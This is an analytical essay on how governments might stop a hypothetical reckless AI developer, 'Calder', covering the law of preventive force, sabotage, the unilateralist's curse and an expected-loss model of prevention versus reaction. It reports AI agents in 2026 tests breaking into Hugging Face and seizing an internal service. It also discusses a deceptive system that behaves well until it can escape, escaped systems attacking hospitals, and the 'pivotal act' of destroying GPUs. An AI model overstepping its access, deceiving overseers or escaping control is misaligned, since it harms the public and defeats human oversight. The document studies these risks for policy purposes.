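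The ban on threats matters for MAIM. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. If China could not lawfully bomb Calder's data centre, it could not lawfully threaten to do so either, although it might be free to threaten milder sabotage.

The Security Council is unlikely to authorise force against an American or Chinese project, because both countries can veto its decisions. That leaves self-defence, and lawyers disagree about how early a state may invoke it. Middle East Eye reports three positions identified by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic. The strictest allows force only after an attack has occurred. A second also allows it when an attack is imminent, and the most permissive allows it against more distant threats, especially to a state's existence. Milanovic says most international lawyers consider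 the last position untenable.

The usual test of imminence comes from a dispute over the Caroline, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, accepted that a state could act before an attack if the need was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation", as quoted in Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). Calder's seven-month training run would leave plenty of time for deliberation.

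Twelve days after Israel's preventive attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. All 15 members voted in favour, including Israel's ally the United States, according to the Council's voting record. The Council considered Iraq entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel. It also recognised every state's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes, a passage that Calder's government could quote in its own defence.

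### How far imminence can stretch

Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 reopened the argument. Nicholas Tsagourias, a British professor of international law, defends them in *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025). He argues that imminence depends on timing and also on factors such as how much harm the attack would do, how likely it is, whether the opponent has attacked before, and whether the defender will have another chance to stop it. He argues that a state that waits for a nuclear attack may not survive to respond, so it may act in its "last window of opportunity". He notes that the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have adopted this wider reading, though he accepts that they may not speak for other states.

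Terry Gill, a Dutch professor of military law, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Articles of War, 2025). He accepts that a state may act before it is attacked, but only with persuasive evidence that the opponent can launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, has taken concrete steps towards one, and cannot be stopped by other means. He found no public sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and negotiations were still under way when Israel struck. He argues that without some limit on timing, self-defence becomes almost the same as preventive war.

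American officials offered further arguments for the war with Iran that began in February 2026. A government text dated 21 April, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), describes the campaign as the latest round of an existing conflict, fought partly in defence of Israel. If a war is already under way, its supporters do not have to show that a new attack was imminent. Secretary of State Marco Rubio did claim imminence. According to Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*, he made the unusual argument that Israel was about to strike Iran and that Iran would probably respond by attacking American bases. If lawyers accepted this, a government could show imminence by pointing to its ally's plans to attack.

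### A corrupted training run

Suppose Chinese agents secretly corrupt Calder's training run, and the company loses two weeks of work. The chips still function and nobody is hurt. Corn and Jensen consider the reverse case, in which the United States poisons the data China uses to train AI, and they think it unlikely to count as a use of force. If they are right, China would not need to claim self-defence. Burning out all 25,000 chips by disabling the cooling would be closer to Stuxnet. Many lawyers think that worm was a use of force, though Corn and Jensen know of no state that has said so.

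Sabotage below that level may still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. According to Corn and Jensen, much depends on the saboteur's aim. Sabotage meant to dictate another government's policy may be coercion, while quietly slowing a company may not be. This is awkward for MAIM, because the demand that makes sabotage a warning would also make it look more like unlawful coercion.

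Governments also disagree about lesser intrusions. France has said that an unauthorised penetration of its computer systems can violate its sovereignty, whereas the United Kingdom has denied that a separate rule of sovereignty exists for cyber operations. Corn and Jensen take the permissive view because they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. Calder's lawyers would probably cite France's position.

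### A missile strike on the data centre

A missile strike is a use of force, so China would have to show that it faced an armed attack. Corn and Jensen think AI development is extremely unlikely to qualify, at least as things stood when they wrote. Tsagourias's wider reading would help China a little, because the harm might be catastrophic and the chance to prevent it might soon pass. But Calder has never attacked anyone and does not plan to. If its system later escaped and killed people in China, an American company would have caused the disaster, and it is hard to call a future accident an attack that the United States is about to launch.

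China would have a stronger claim to self-defence if the American government intended to use the system to disarm China and had begun preparing to do so. The law of self-defence therefore protects a careless developer more than an aggressive one, even if their projects are equally dangerous to outsiders.

States can consent by treaty to measures on their own territory, but the treaty does not bind countries that never joined. According to MIRI, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement. A strike on a non-member would still need the Security Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defence.

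Other governments may tolerate an unlawful strike. Gill suggests that a few uses of force might be excusable though unlawful, including the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, the Kosovo campaign, and perhaps Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor in 2007. In each case, he argues, there was almost no prospect of a negotiated settlement, and the force went no further than the emergency required. China would come closer to meeting those conditions if Washington had refused inspections for months and its strike hit one empty building. It would not meet them if it killed Calder's engineers or attacked while talks continued.

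### An escaped system attacking other countries

If Calder's system has escaped and is disabling hospitals in several countries, nobody needs to argue about imminence. But the defenders may have to act in a country that has done nothing wrong. Suppose 50 copies are running on servers in Brazil. With Brazil's consent, foreign specialists could help remove them without breaking the ban on force. Consent would also be the quickest route, because Brazilian officials could order the servers' owners to cooperate.

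If Brazil refused or could not act, the legality of using force there would be disputed. The United States and some other governments claim a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, but many states reject this doctrine. Terranova (2023) examines the doctrine in connection with AI and proposes, among other reforms, removing the word "unable". This would protect Brazil from attack if it had tried to remove the copies and failed. The hospitals' governments would then have to keep offering help while the system continued its attacks.

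The doctrine was also designed for terrorists and militias. An escaped system has no members or commanders, and no international court has decided whether software that nobody controls can commit an armed attack. Governments could avoid this question by keeping their response below the level of force, for instance by remotely deleting the copies without damaging the servers. They might then plead necessity, a defence in international law for a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to avert a grave and imminent danger. A state cannot plead necessity if it helped create the danger, so states harmed by the system could do so more easily than the United States, which had let Calder carry on.

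### Three moral tests

Some philosophers would allow a first strike in more cases than the Caroline test does. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a state may strike first if three conditions hold: an opponent has shown an intent to injure it, the opponent is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the state's risk. He did not think a rival's growing strength was enough by itself. Walzer thought Israel met these conditions in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai.

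Calder meets only part of this test. It is certainly preparing something, and waiting may make the danger worse, but its founders sincerely deny that their system is dangerous and do not want to hurt anyone. The test would cover Calder if it required recklessness instead of intent. However, Walzer requires intent partly to stop states from going to war over their own fears, and a charge of recklessness against a foreign company would rest largely on such fears. An escaped system is easier to judge because it is already doing harm.

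David Luban, an American legal philosopher, objected in *Preventive War* (2004) to a general licence for attacking states that might become dangerous. Under it, two rivals that feared each other could both claim a right to strike, and each would have a reason to do so first. Governments would also use the licence badly, because they misjudge threats and tend to favour their own interests. Still, the case for prevention can seem persuasive. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise.

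A general licence would be especially hard on a developer accused of hiding a danger. The developer could not clear itself by denying the charge, because a company would call its system safe whether or not it was. Luban would allow a narrow exception for attacks on rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, violent ideology, record of violence and growing capacity to do harm. Calder's denial would hardly matter under this exception, because the company has no such record. Luban's rule would therefore prevent many needless wars, but it would also protect a peaceful developer that really was about to lose control of its system.

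In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose permitting preventive force against grave threats to basic human rights, but only if those who use it are answerable for the decision. A government would present its evidence to the Security Council before acting, and an impartial body would later examine whether the facts justified the attack. States that had attacked without good reason would face penalties, and states that had opposed justified action would also have to answer for their opposition. If the Council failed to act, a coalition of democratic states could consider the case under similar rules.

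This proposal gives a developer that denies the danger a chance to prove it is right. Calder could show its test results at the hearing and admit inspectors. If it refused, the refusal would count against it without proving the charge. The later review would be harder, because after a strike on Calder's half-finished training run the feared system would not exist, and nobody could show whether it would have been misaligned. After a war over suspected chemical weapons, by contrast, inspectors can search for the weapons. Reviewers could study any surviving checkpoints, but they would mostly have to judge whether the attacker's fears were reasonable given what it knew. A government that expected this review would have a reason to keep careful records and avoid destroying evidence.

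### Who decides that a developer is reckless

Recklessness depends on what careful, informed outsiders would accept, but somebody has to choose those outsiders. A rival government may be well informed, but it gains if the project fails, while Calder's own government gains if it succeeds. In nuclear disputes, the International Atomic Energy Agency has provided more neutral evidence. When the Security Council condemned the Osirak raid, it relied on the agency's testimony that Iraq had satisfactorily applied safeguards. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations shortly before Israel attacked, and Tsagourias cites the finding in Israel's favour. No international body inspects frontier AI developers in this way.

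If each government decides for itself whether to stop a developer, problems arise even if all of them are honest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each person can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge the effects. If any one of them can act alone, the action happens whenever the most optimistic person favours it. Harmful actions then happen too often, and more often as the group grows.

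If each of N states has a probability p of wrongly deciding to strike, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one strikes by mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose five states can each strike Calder, its project is harmless, and each state has a 5% chance of a mistaken alarm. The chance of at least one mistaken strike is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With ten states it would be 40%.

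In practice, states' errors are rarely independent. Allies share intelligence, and several governments may trust the same defector or misread the same leaked test. Before the 2003 Iraq war, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one informant handled by German intelligence, and his story was false. The table compares three possibilities in which each state still has a 5% chance of error. In the middle row, a single false report has a 2% chance of misleading all five states, and their other errors are independent.

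| Errors among the five states | At least one is mistaken | At least three are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23% | 0.1% |
| Partly shared | 16% | 2% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% |

Correlated errors make it less likely that somebody will strike by mistake, because the states tend to be right or wrong together. They also make it less useful to require agreement before a strike. If errors are independent, requiring three of the five states to agree almost eliminates mistaken strikes, but if all five rely on the same bad report, the requirement doesn't prevent the mistake. Governments that want to check one another's judgement therefore need separate sources of information.

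Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. States could share their evidence and reasoning before they decide, though they may still disagree and may have secrets they cannot share. They could agree to follow a majority vote or an existing legal procedure. A state that cannot consult the others could ask what it would think if it were the only one in favour, and raise its standard of proof accordingly. Under each remedy, a government may have to hold back even when it still believes a strike is right.

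A rule requiring unanimity would create the same problem in reverse, since one mistaken refusal could block a justified action. If the danger were real and five states each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly denying it, the chance of at least one veto would be 23%. Bostrom and colleagues give the Security Council as an example of a body with vetoes.

Another question is who should have a vote on stopping a developer. Limiting the vote to states able to strike would favour action, because some of the other states may have decided against building the means to strike. It would also exclude most of the people whom a strike or an escaped system would harm. Barnett and Scher count international legitimacy as an advantage of a coordinated halt to frontier AI, and one reason is that many governments could help set the rules before anyone accused a particular developer.

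The curse applies to developers too. If ten companies are able to build a dangerous system and nine decide against it, the tenth can go ahead because it has the most favourable view of the risks. Calder's founders may be in this position. They should doubt their own judgement because better-informed competitors have held back, just as a government should doubt its judgement if it is alone in wanting to bomb them.

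*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the argument is too hard on people who act alone. It points to Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and other dissenters who did a great deal of good, though it accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a habit of conformity might not have improved history overall. But these dissenters mostly resisted an injustice at their own risk, whereas a state that bombs a data centre puts other people at risk and cannot undo a resulting war if it turns out to be wrong.

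### A decisive act by one careful developer

Some people have suggested that one company could stop the others by itself. Yudkowsky argues that a safe system too weak to affect other developers would only postpone disaster, because they would soon be able to build dangerous ones. The first careful developer would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that prevented everyone else from doing so. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips most often used for AI, though he means it to show how much power is required, not as a plan. In public he has asked governments to act instead. *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, his 2023 appeal, calls for multinational agreements to shut down large chip clusters, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces.

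The AI researcher Andrew Critch rejects the idea of a private pivotal act in *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022). He agrees that a careless project could cause human extinction if the world lets it continue, but denies that the first company with a safe system must therefore attack the rest. While building such a system, the company would probably develop other surprising abilities, which it could demonstrate to influential people outside the industry. Those people could then help bring in regulation.

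He also thinks the intention would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company planning to destroy its competitors' hardware would have to hire people who were willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Other laboratories would learn of the plan when employees changed jobs, and would race to finish first or fear for their safety. The staff who controlled a powerful system would feel pressure to use it quickly. The attack would also depend on an AI that might be deceiving its makers.

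A commenter on *Pivotal Act Intentions* replied that aiming for a pivotal act could still be the right strategy despite the problems such intentions would cause. This is fair, because a very dangerous plan could be the best one if every alternative led to extinction. The incidents of 2026 partly tested Critch's alternative. They were accidents, not demonstrations, but they alarmed outsiders, and the White House accord and the American–Chinese talks followed within months. But no government had gained the power to stop a training run, so people who share Yudkowsky's view could say that persuasion was still too slow.

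The argument for private action is weakest on who would carry it out. It depends on the attacker being a careful developer with a safe system, but Calder's founders would describe themselves the same way. If companies accepted a rule that careful developers may disable careless ones, each would apply it to the others. Courts would still treat the attack as a crime, and other governments might treat it as an attack by the company's home state.

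Critch thinks humanity should develop precise ways to destroy hardware, such as small non-nuclear pulse devices, for use against an escaped AI system or an irresponsible state. He objects only to AI companies planning for their use. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he describes an "AI immune system" in which many actors make the internet more secure and install devices that can shut down dangerous machines. Somebody would still have to decide when to trigger those devices, and a false alarm would be harmful, but no single company would make that decision for everyone.

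### The people who bear the risk

All these limits on force protect Calder, its government and people who might die in a war, but not the people Calder endangers, who also have a claim to protection. The company's investors and staff chose to take part in the project and will profit if it succeeds. Nearly everyone else who would suffer if the system escaped has no say in the project and may not know it exists.

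Calder could not justify this by promising compensation. Selling all its chips for the $780 million they cost would raise about ten cents for each person alive, and money cannot compensate people who have died. The usual threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company little reason to weigh other people's losses against its own gains.

Requiring consent from everyone put at risk would go too far. Airlines fly over houses, and drivers endanger pedestrians, without asking each person's permission. If one objector could stop any risky activity, almost nothing could happen, including research that might cure the sick. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable standard in 2003. A person may fairly be exposed to a risk if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, benefit from ambulances and deliveries,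 and the law requires drivers to take tests and carry insurance. Calder's project currently fails this standard because people abroad have no assurance of sharing its benefits and no way to require precautions.

International law already recognises a claim of this kind. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged farms and forests in the United States. It said that no state may allow its territory to be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, provided there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The United States would have a similar duty to keep Calder from harming other countries, but it would be much harder to provide such evidence for a disaster that has not yet happened.

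The lack of consent counts against an attacker as well. People living near the data centre, patients whose hospital stores its records there, and everyone who might die in a wider war would not have agreed to a Chinese strike. Outsiders can more easily claim a right to information about the project, to independent inspection, and to a hearing before a body that can order a pause. If Washington refused all of these, other countries would have good grounds for sanctions and a stronger moral case for sabotage that harmed nobody than if they had never asked.

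## Weighing action too early against action too late

An inspector who visited Calder on the day it ordered its chips would find very little to report, while one who arrived after its system escaped would have plenty of evidence but few good ways to use it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this as a general dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

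A misaligned system could make the late stage much worse. Governments could still remove lead from petrol decades after it began poisoning people because oil companies obeyed the new rules. An escaped system would not obey, and by the time governments acted, it might be running on more machines than anyone could find.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to correct. Refusing Calder's chip order is that kind of decision. If the project later looks harmless, the government can approve the order, and Calder will have lost some time and money. By contrast, nobody can undo a missile strike on a harmless data centre. The advice is less helpful on whether to let Calder go ahead, because a government might discover that mistake only when it is too late to correct it.

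The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into limiting harm when it comes. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses Marchant and Stevens's list of four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution come before any harm, while liability and resilience mainly deal with harm that has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI poorly, because a system's risks are very hard to establish before anyone uses it. They prefer resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. A government following this advice would spend money on preparation early but mostly avoid restricting developers early.

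### The time between clear evidence and loss of control

The dilemma is manageable if there is a period when the danger is clear and outsiders can still stop the project. Suppose most governments would be convinced of the danger once Calder's system reached one level of capability, but could no longer control it at a higher level, and that moving between the two would take 24 months at today's pace. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, it would take 73 days, less than the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email to the Australian government.

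An intelligence explosion could shorten the interval. If the first generation of AI took 12 months to build and each later one took 30% less time than the one before, ten generations would take 39 months instead of ten years, and the last would take about two weeks. But some work, such as experiments that tie up thousands of chips, may not speed up. If experiments took six months of every generation and only the rest of the work got faster, ten generations would take more than six and a half years. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over which of these patterns is more realistic.

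The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects a self-improving loop to begin within 2 to 10 years. It argues that AI companies face little regulation and are skilled at using AI, so they can adopt new models immediately. It predicts a curve that becomes extremely steep rather than a sudden jump. Delaney adds that chip production and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude, so an intelligence explosion could go a long way before reaching physical limits.

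Narayanan and Kapoor, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, expect automation to play a gradually larger part in AI research, which already relies heavily on AI. They point out that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, yet the transformer has remained the dominant design for most of a decade, so more research does not always bring more new ideas. Mazarr also expects gradual progress and thinks superintelligence will need new kinds of model. The evidence so far fits both gradual and rapid progress, because the coding agents that already help build new systems do not show how much faster research would go without people.

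Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, and that people adopt it slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand their tests on real roads. The forecasters reply that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay may only reflect how much data AI systems have needed, and that amount could fall. In any case, slow adoption would give Calder's neighbours limited protection. A system that does the company's own research needs no outside customers, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them with important work.

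### Whether warning incidents would come first

A government that doubts the danger might still act after a frightening accident. Mazarr predicts a long chain of "threat moments", including attacks by people using AI and harm that AI systems cause on their own. The breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 fit the second description.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also gives a general reason to expect accidents. It applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, because small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw and there is too little slack to correct them. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems that already had these weaknesses. Jackson, a researcher at RAND, cites cases of agents leaking sensitive information and wiping companies' code, and a survey in which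 only one in five firms adopting AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. He expects such accidents to become a normal part of business.

But the most dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to escape. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an important engineering problem, and say that better AI will also help developers detect it. They add that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some quickly would fail those early tests, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

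In 2026, faults did appear early, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but developers did not always respond as they expect. OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service, and the tests resumed two days later. The AI Futures Project gives an earlier example from 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Grok's developer withdrew it briefly, and millions of people went on asking it questions after it returned.

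People can also draw the wrong lesson from an accident. When an agent breaks into a company and nobody is hurt, a worried official sees evidence of danger, while Calder's founders see evidence that the damage is bearable. Frequent minor accidents may make the founders' reading more common. Even the incidents of 2026 did not lead to any government gaining the power to stop a training run.

Governments could improve on this by deciding in advance what they would do. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply to AI an intelligence practice called indications and warning, in which analysts agree beforehand which signs would point to an attack. A law could require a set response to such a sign. For instance, if a developer's agents took control of computers outside their test environment, the developer would have to stop its largest training runs until independent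 inspectors had examined the cause. The founders of Calder could not avoid this rule by denying that AI is dangerous, but the rule would work only alongside a duty to look for break-ins.

### A model with reaction behind prevention

Outsiders can try prevention and still react if it fails. A simple model shows how large a loss they should accept in order to try prevention first. Let p be the chance that Calder's project turns dangerous and s the chance that prevention works. Let C be the expected loss from prevention itself, including the risk of any war it might start, and R the loss outsiders should expect if a dangerous system runs and they have to react to it.

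Without prevention, the expected loss is p × R. With prevention, outsiders pay C, and a dangerous system still runs with probability p × (1 − s), so the expected loss is C + p(1 − s)R. Prevention is the better choice when

p × s × R > C

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and reacting to a dangerous project causes a loss of 50 and works half the time. R, the expected loss from relying on reaction once a project turns dangerous, is then 50 + 0.5 × 1,000, or 550. If the project has a 10% chance of turning dangerous and prevention works 60% of the time, prevention is worth a loss of up to 0.1 × 0.6 × 550, or 33. A chip control that causes a loss of 5 is therefore worthwhile. A strike with a 5% chance of starting a war that causes a loss of 1,000 is not, because the risk of war alone adds an expected loss of 50, which is more than 33.

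Both results depend on how often reaction works and how likely the danger is. If reaction worked 95% of the time, R would fall to 100 and prevention would be worth only 6. If reaction still worked 50% of the time but the chance of danger rose to 30%, prevention would be worth 99.

| Chance of danger | How often reaction works | Most that prevention is worth | Chip control costing 5 | Strike costing 50 |
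|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 33 | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 10% | 95% | 6 | Barely worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 30% | 50% | 99 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

Better reaction can partly replace prevention. In the first row, doing nothing in advance leaves an expected loss of 55, and adding the chip control reduces the total to 27. Raising reaction's success rate to 95% instead would reduce the total to 10, before counting what the improvement cost. Doing both would reduce it to 9, so the chip control would add little. But nobody has shown that reaction could work close to 95% of the time against a system that had spread. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise thought a successful response would depend on plans and capabilities built before the crisis, so even a strategy of reacting later requires early spending.

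In the model, a warning incident should also count for less the more often harmless projects have one. Suppose the chance of danger is 10%, and that Calder would have an alarming incident 80% of the time if its project were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were harmless. An incident would then raise the chance of danger to 31%, about the level in the last row. If harmless projects had incidents 60% of the time, an incident would raise it only to 13%. Prevention would then be worth 43, and the strike would no longer be worthwhile. A dangerous system that hid its intentions well might cause no more incidents than a harmless one, in which case outsiders would learn nothing from them.

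Waiting for a warning would make outsiders more certain of the danger but less able to prevent it. By the time Calder has an incident, it will already have its chips and perhaps a half-trained model. If prevention then works only 30% of the time instead of 60%, it is worth about 51 even after the warning, roughly equal to the losses from the strike.

### Weaknesses of the model

The most disputed number is p, the chance of danger. According to the Hungarian outlet Origo, Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity within a decade at more than 10%. That estimate covers the whole industry, so it doesn't directly apply to Calder. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such figures at all. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes and no reliable theory to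 use instead. Forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If p ranges from 0.1% to 30%, the maximum value of prevention ranges from 0.33 to 99.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements could settle the question. This is a good reason to pay for research. But astronomers could measure the asteroid years before it arrived, whereas the decisive evidence about Calder's system might come only from running it.

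People can still use the model to work backwards from a decision. With the other numbers unchanged, the chip control is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1.5%, and the strike only if it is above 15%. An official who rejects the chip control must believe either that the danger is very unlikely or that another number is wrong. This does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That objection is a further reason against prevention, and nobody knows how to put a number on it.

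Another problem is that successful prevention is permanent in the model, although many measures only cause delay. A delay is valuable if people use it well. If researchers made enough progress in a year to lower the chance of danger from 10% to 8%, prevention that worked 60% of the time would be worth 6.6, not 33. If officials used the year to raise reaction's success rate from 50% to 75%, the delay would be worth 15. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the case for racing, but reports its supporters' argument that safety researchers need more capable systems to study, so a delay would also slow their work. Lengthening a delay by force also risks war. The expected harm from six strikes, each with a 5% chance of starting a war, would be about 265, well above the 99 that prevention is worth even when the chance of danger is 30%.

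Developers may also respond to prevention by hiding. Suppose Calder evades an attempt to stop it and moves its work to secret sites, where reaction would succeed only 10% of the time. The loss from a dangerous system would then be 950 instead of 550. Prevention that worked 60% of the time would be worth 17, about half as much as before. If it worked only 30% of the time, outsiders would be worse off than if they had done nothing, even if the attempt had no other downside. Threats of sabotage carry more of this risk than chip controls, because a developer without chips has little to hide.

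Finally, the model covers only one project, but reaction has to succeed against every reckless developer. If ten misaligned systems ran over the years and reaction stopped each of them 95% of the time, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 60%. If prevention first had a 60% chance of working in each case, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all ten would rise to 82%. *Against racing to AGI* makes the related point that many of the dangers could arise long after developers have built the first human-level systems. Defenders would probably learn from each incident, which the calculation ignores, but later systems would probably also be more capable.

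### Where the main positions differ

The table describes four positions in this debate by how their supporters would fill in the model. The entries are an interpretation, because few supporters state the numbers.

| Position | Chance of danger | Chance that prevention works | Cost of prevention | Loss if outsiders rely on reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | High if AI does all the research | High while data centres are exposed | Acceptable, since a race may cause war anyway | Very high |
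| International halt | High for any superintelligence | High if the main powers agree | High but bearable | Close to total |
| Rideout | Uncertain | Low for attacks on rivals | Very high for attacks on rivals | Lower with preparation |
| Resilience | Unknown, probably low | Low | High, including concentrated power | Lower with preparation |

Hendrycks and colleagues combine chip controls, a form of prevention with a low C, with threats of sabotage (MAIM), which have a high C. If, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, much of the risk of war comes from the race itself, C should include only the extra risk that sabotage adds. If the race had a 3% chance of causing a war without sabotage and a 5% chance with it, C would be 20 instead of 50, and sabotage would be worthwhile even at a 10% chance of danger. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments are unlikely to accept inspections without strong pressure,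 so threats now could lead to a safer agreement later.

This argument holds only if the risk of war is high even without threats, and nobody has measured that risk. If Mazarr is right that neither Washington nor Beijing yet expects a sudden and lasting defeat, threats could make them fear one, and C could be above 50. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that this fear will come anyway as AI improves, and that governments will handle it better if they have already discussed their limits.

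MIRI's researchers differ from the others mainly in thinking that a catastrophe would be worse and that reacting would achieve less. Barnett and Scher regard human extinction as the likely result if developers build superintelligence soon. If the loss from a catastrophe in the model were 10,000 instead of 1,000, R would be 5,050, and a strike with a loss of 50 would be worthwhile even if the chance of danger were only 2%. Barnett and Scher still prefer an agreed halt because they think it would involve much less risk of war, and their ratings of four possible futures show this difference.

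| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful rule that becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and those for a halt assume that governments have managed to establish one. Barnett and Scher concede that this would be difficult, that it would delay the benefits of AI, and that the research needed to end the halt safely could take decades. The best reply on feasibility is that rivals may cooperate once they see the danger as shared. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies* adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to its model of the race, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.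 But that result depends on leaders perceiving the risks, and Calder's founders are among a number of people who don't.

Frelinger and Mueller, two RAND researchers, propose the Rideout strategy for governments that do not know how AI will develop. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter new military uses of AI, so that no rival could expect to gain much from an attack. It would not try to win the race to human-level AI or to slow it down. In the model, this strategy lowers the losses from a rival's success and avoids the risk of striking first.

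Jackson adds that such preparation may help a country compete by making it more resilient. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains 90 and loses 15. The second country would catch up ten years after the first started. A government that believed this would have less reason to let its developers rush.

The main objection to Rideout is that it may be too slow. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence survived because weapons improved gradually, which gave each side time to protect its forces. If the United States had acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, both sides would have been tempted to strike first. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned assessment of the Rideout paper, makes the same objection about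 AI that improves itself at machine speed. It also finds an inconsistency in the paper, which casts doubt on whether governments can tell when a rival is close to human-level AI but relies on a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous military uses in time. A weapon that a rival is testing or deploying is usually easier to see than progress inside a laboratory, which partly resolves the inconsistency.

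Rideout also does less about carelessness than about rivalry, and it would leave Calder's founders free to continue.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject nonproliferation, by which they mean policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on publishing weights. They doubt it can work, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs are falling, and malicious people can ignore licensing rules. They also think it does harm. If it left most of the economy relying on a few models, one flaw could affect everybody, much as computer worms once spread through Windows machines. Fewer outside researchers would be able to study the most advanced systems, and a society that trusted restrictions would be badly prepared when weights leaked.

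In September 2026, Origo proposed four layers of defence. Developers would try to give AI systems the right goals and would limit what the systems could do if that failed. Defenders would use AI to protect important networks, and everyone would prepare plans to restore essential services after a successful attack. The last two layers strengthen the places an attack would damage. Much depends on them when a developer is careless, because a developer like Calder would neglect the first two.

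Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up in every field, and give biological weapons as an example where attack looks much easier. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that controls on dangerous materials and laboratory equipment work whether or not an attacker uses AI. That is true of an attacker who needs to buy those things, but the controls offer less protection against a misaligned system that attacks through computer networks. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about enforcement are more convincing for models than for chips, because Calder could know exactly how to train its system and still lack the hardware.

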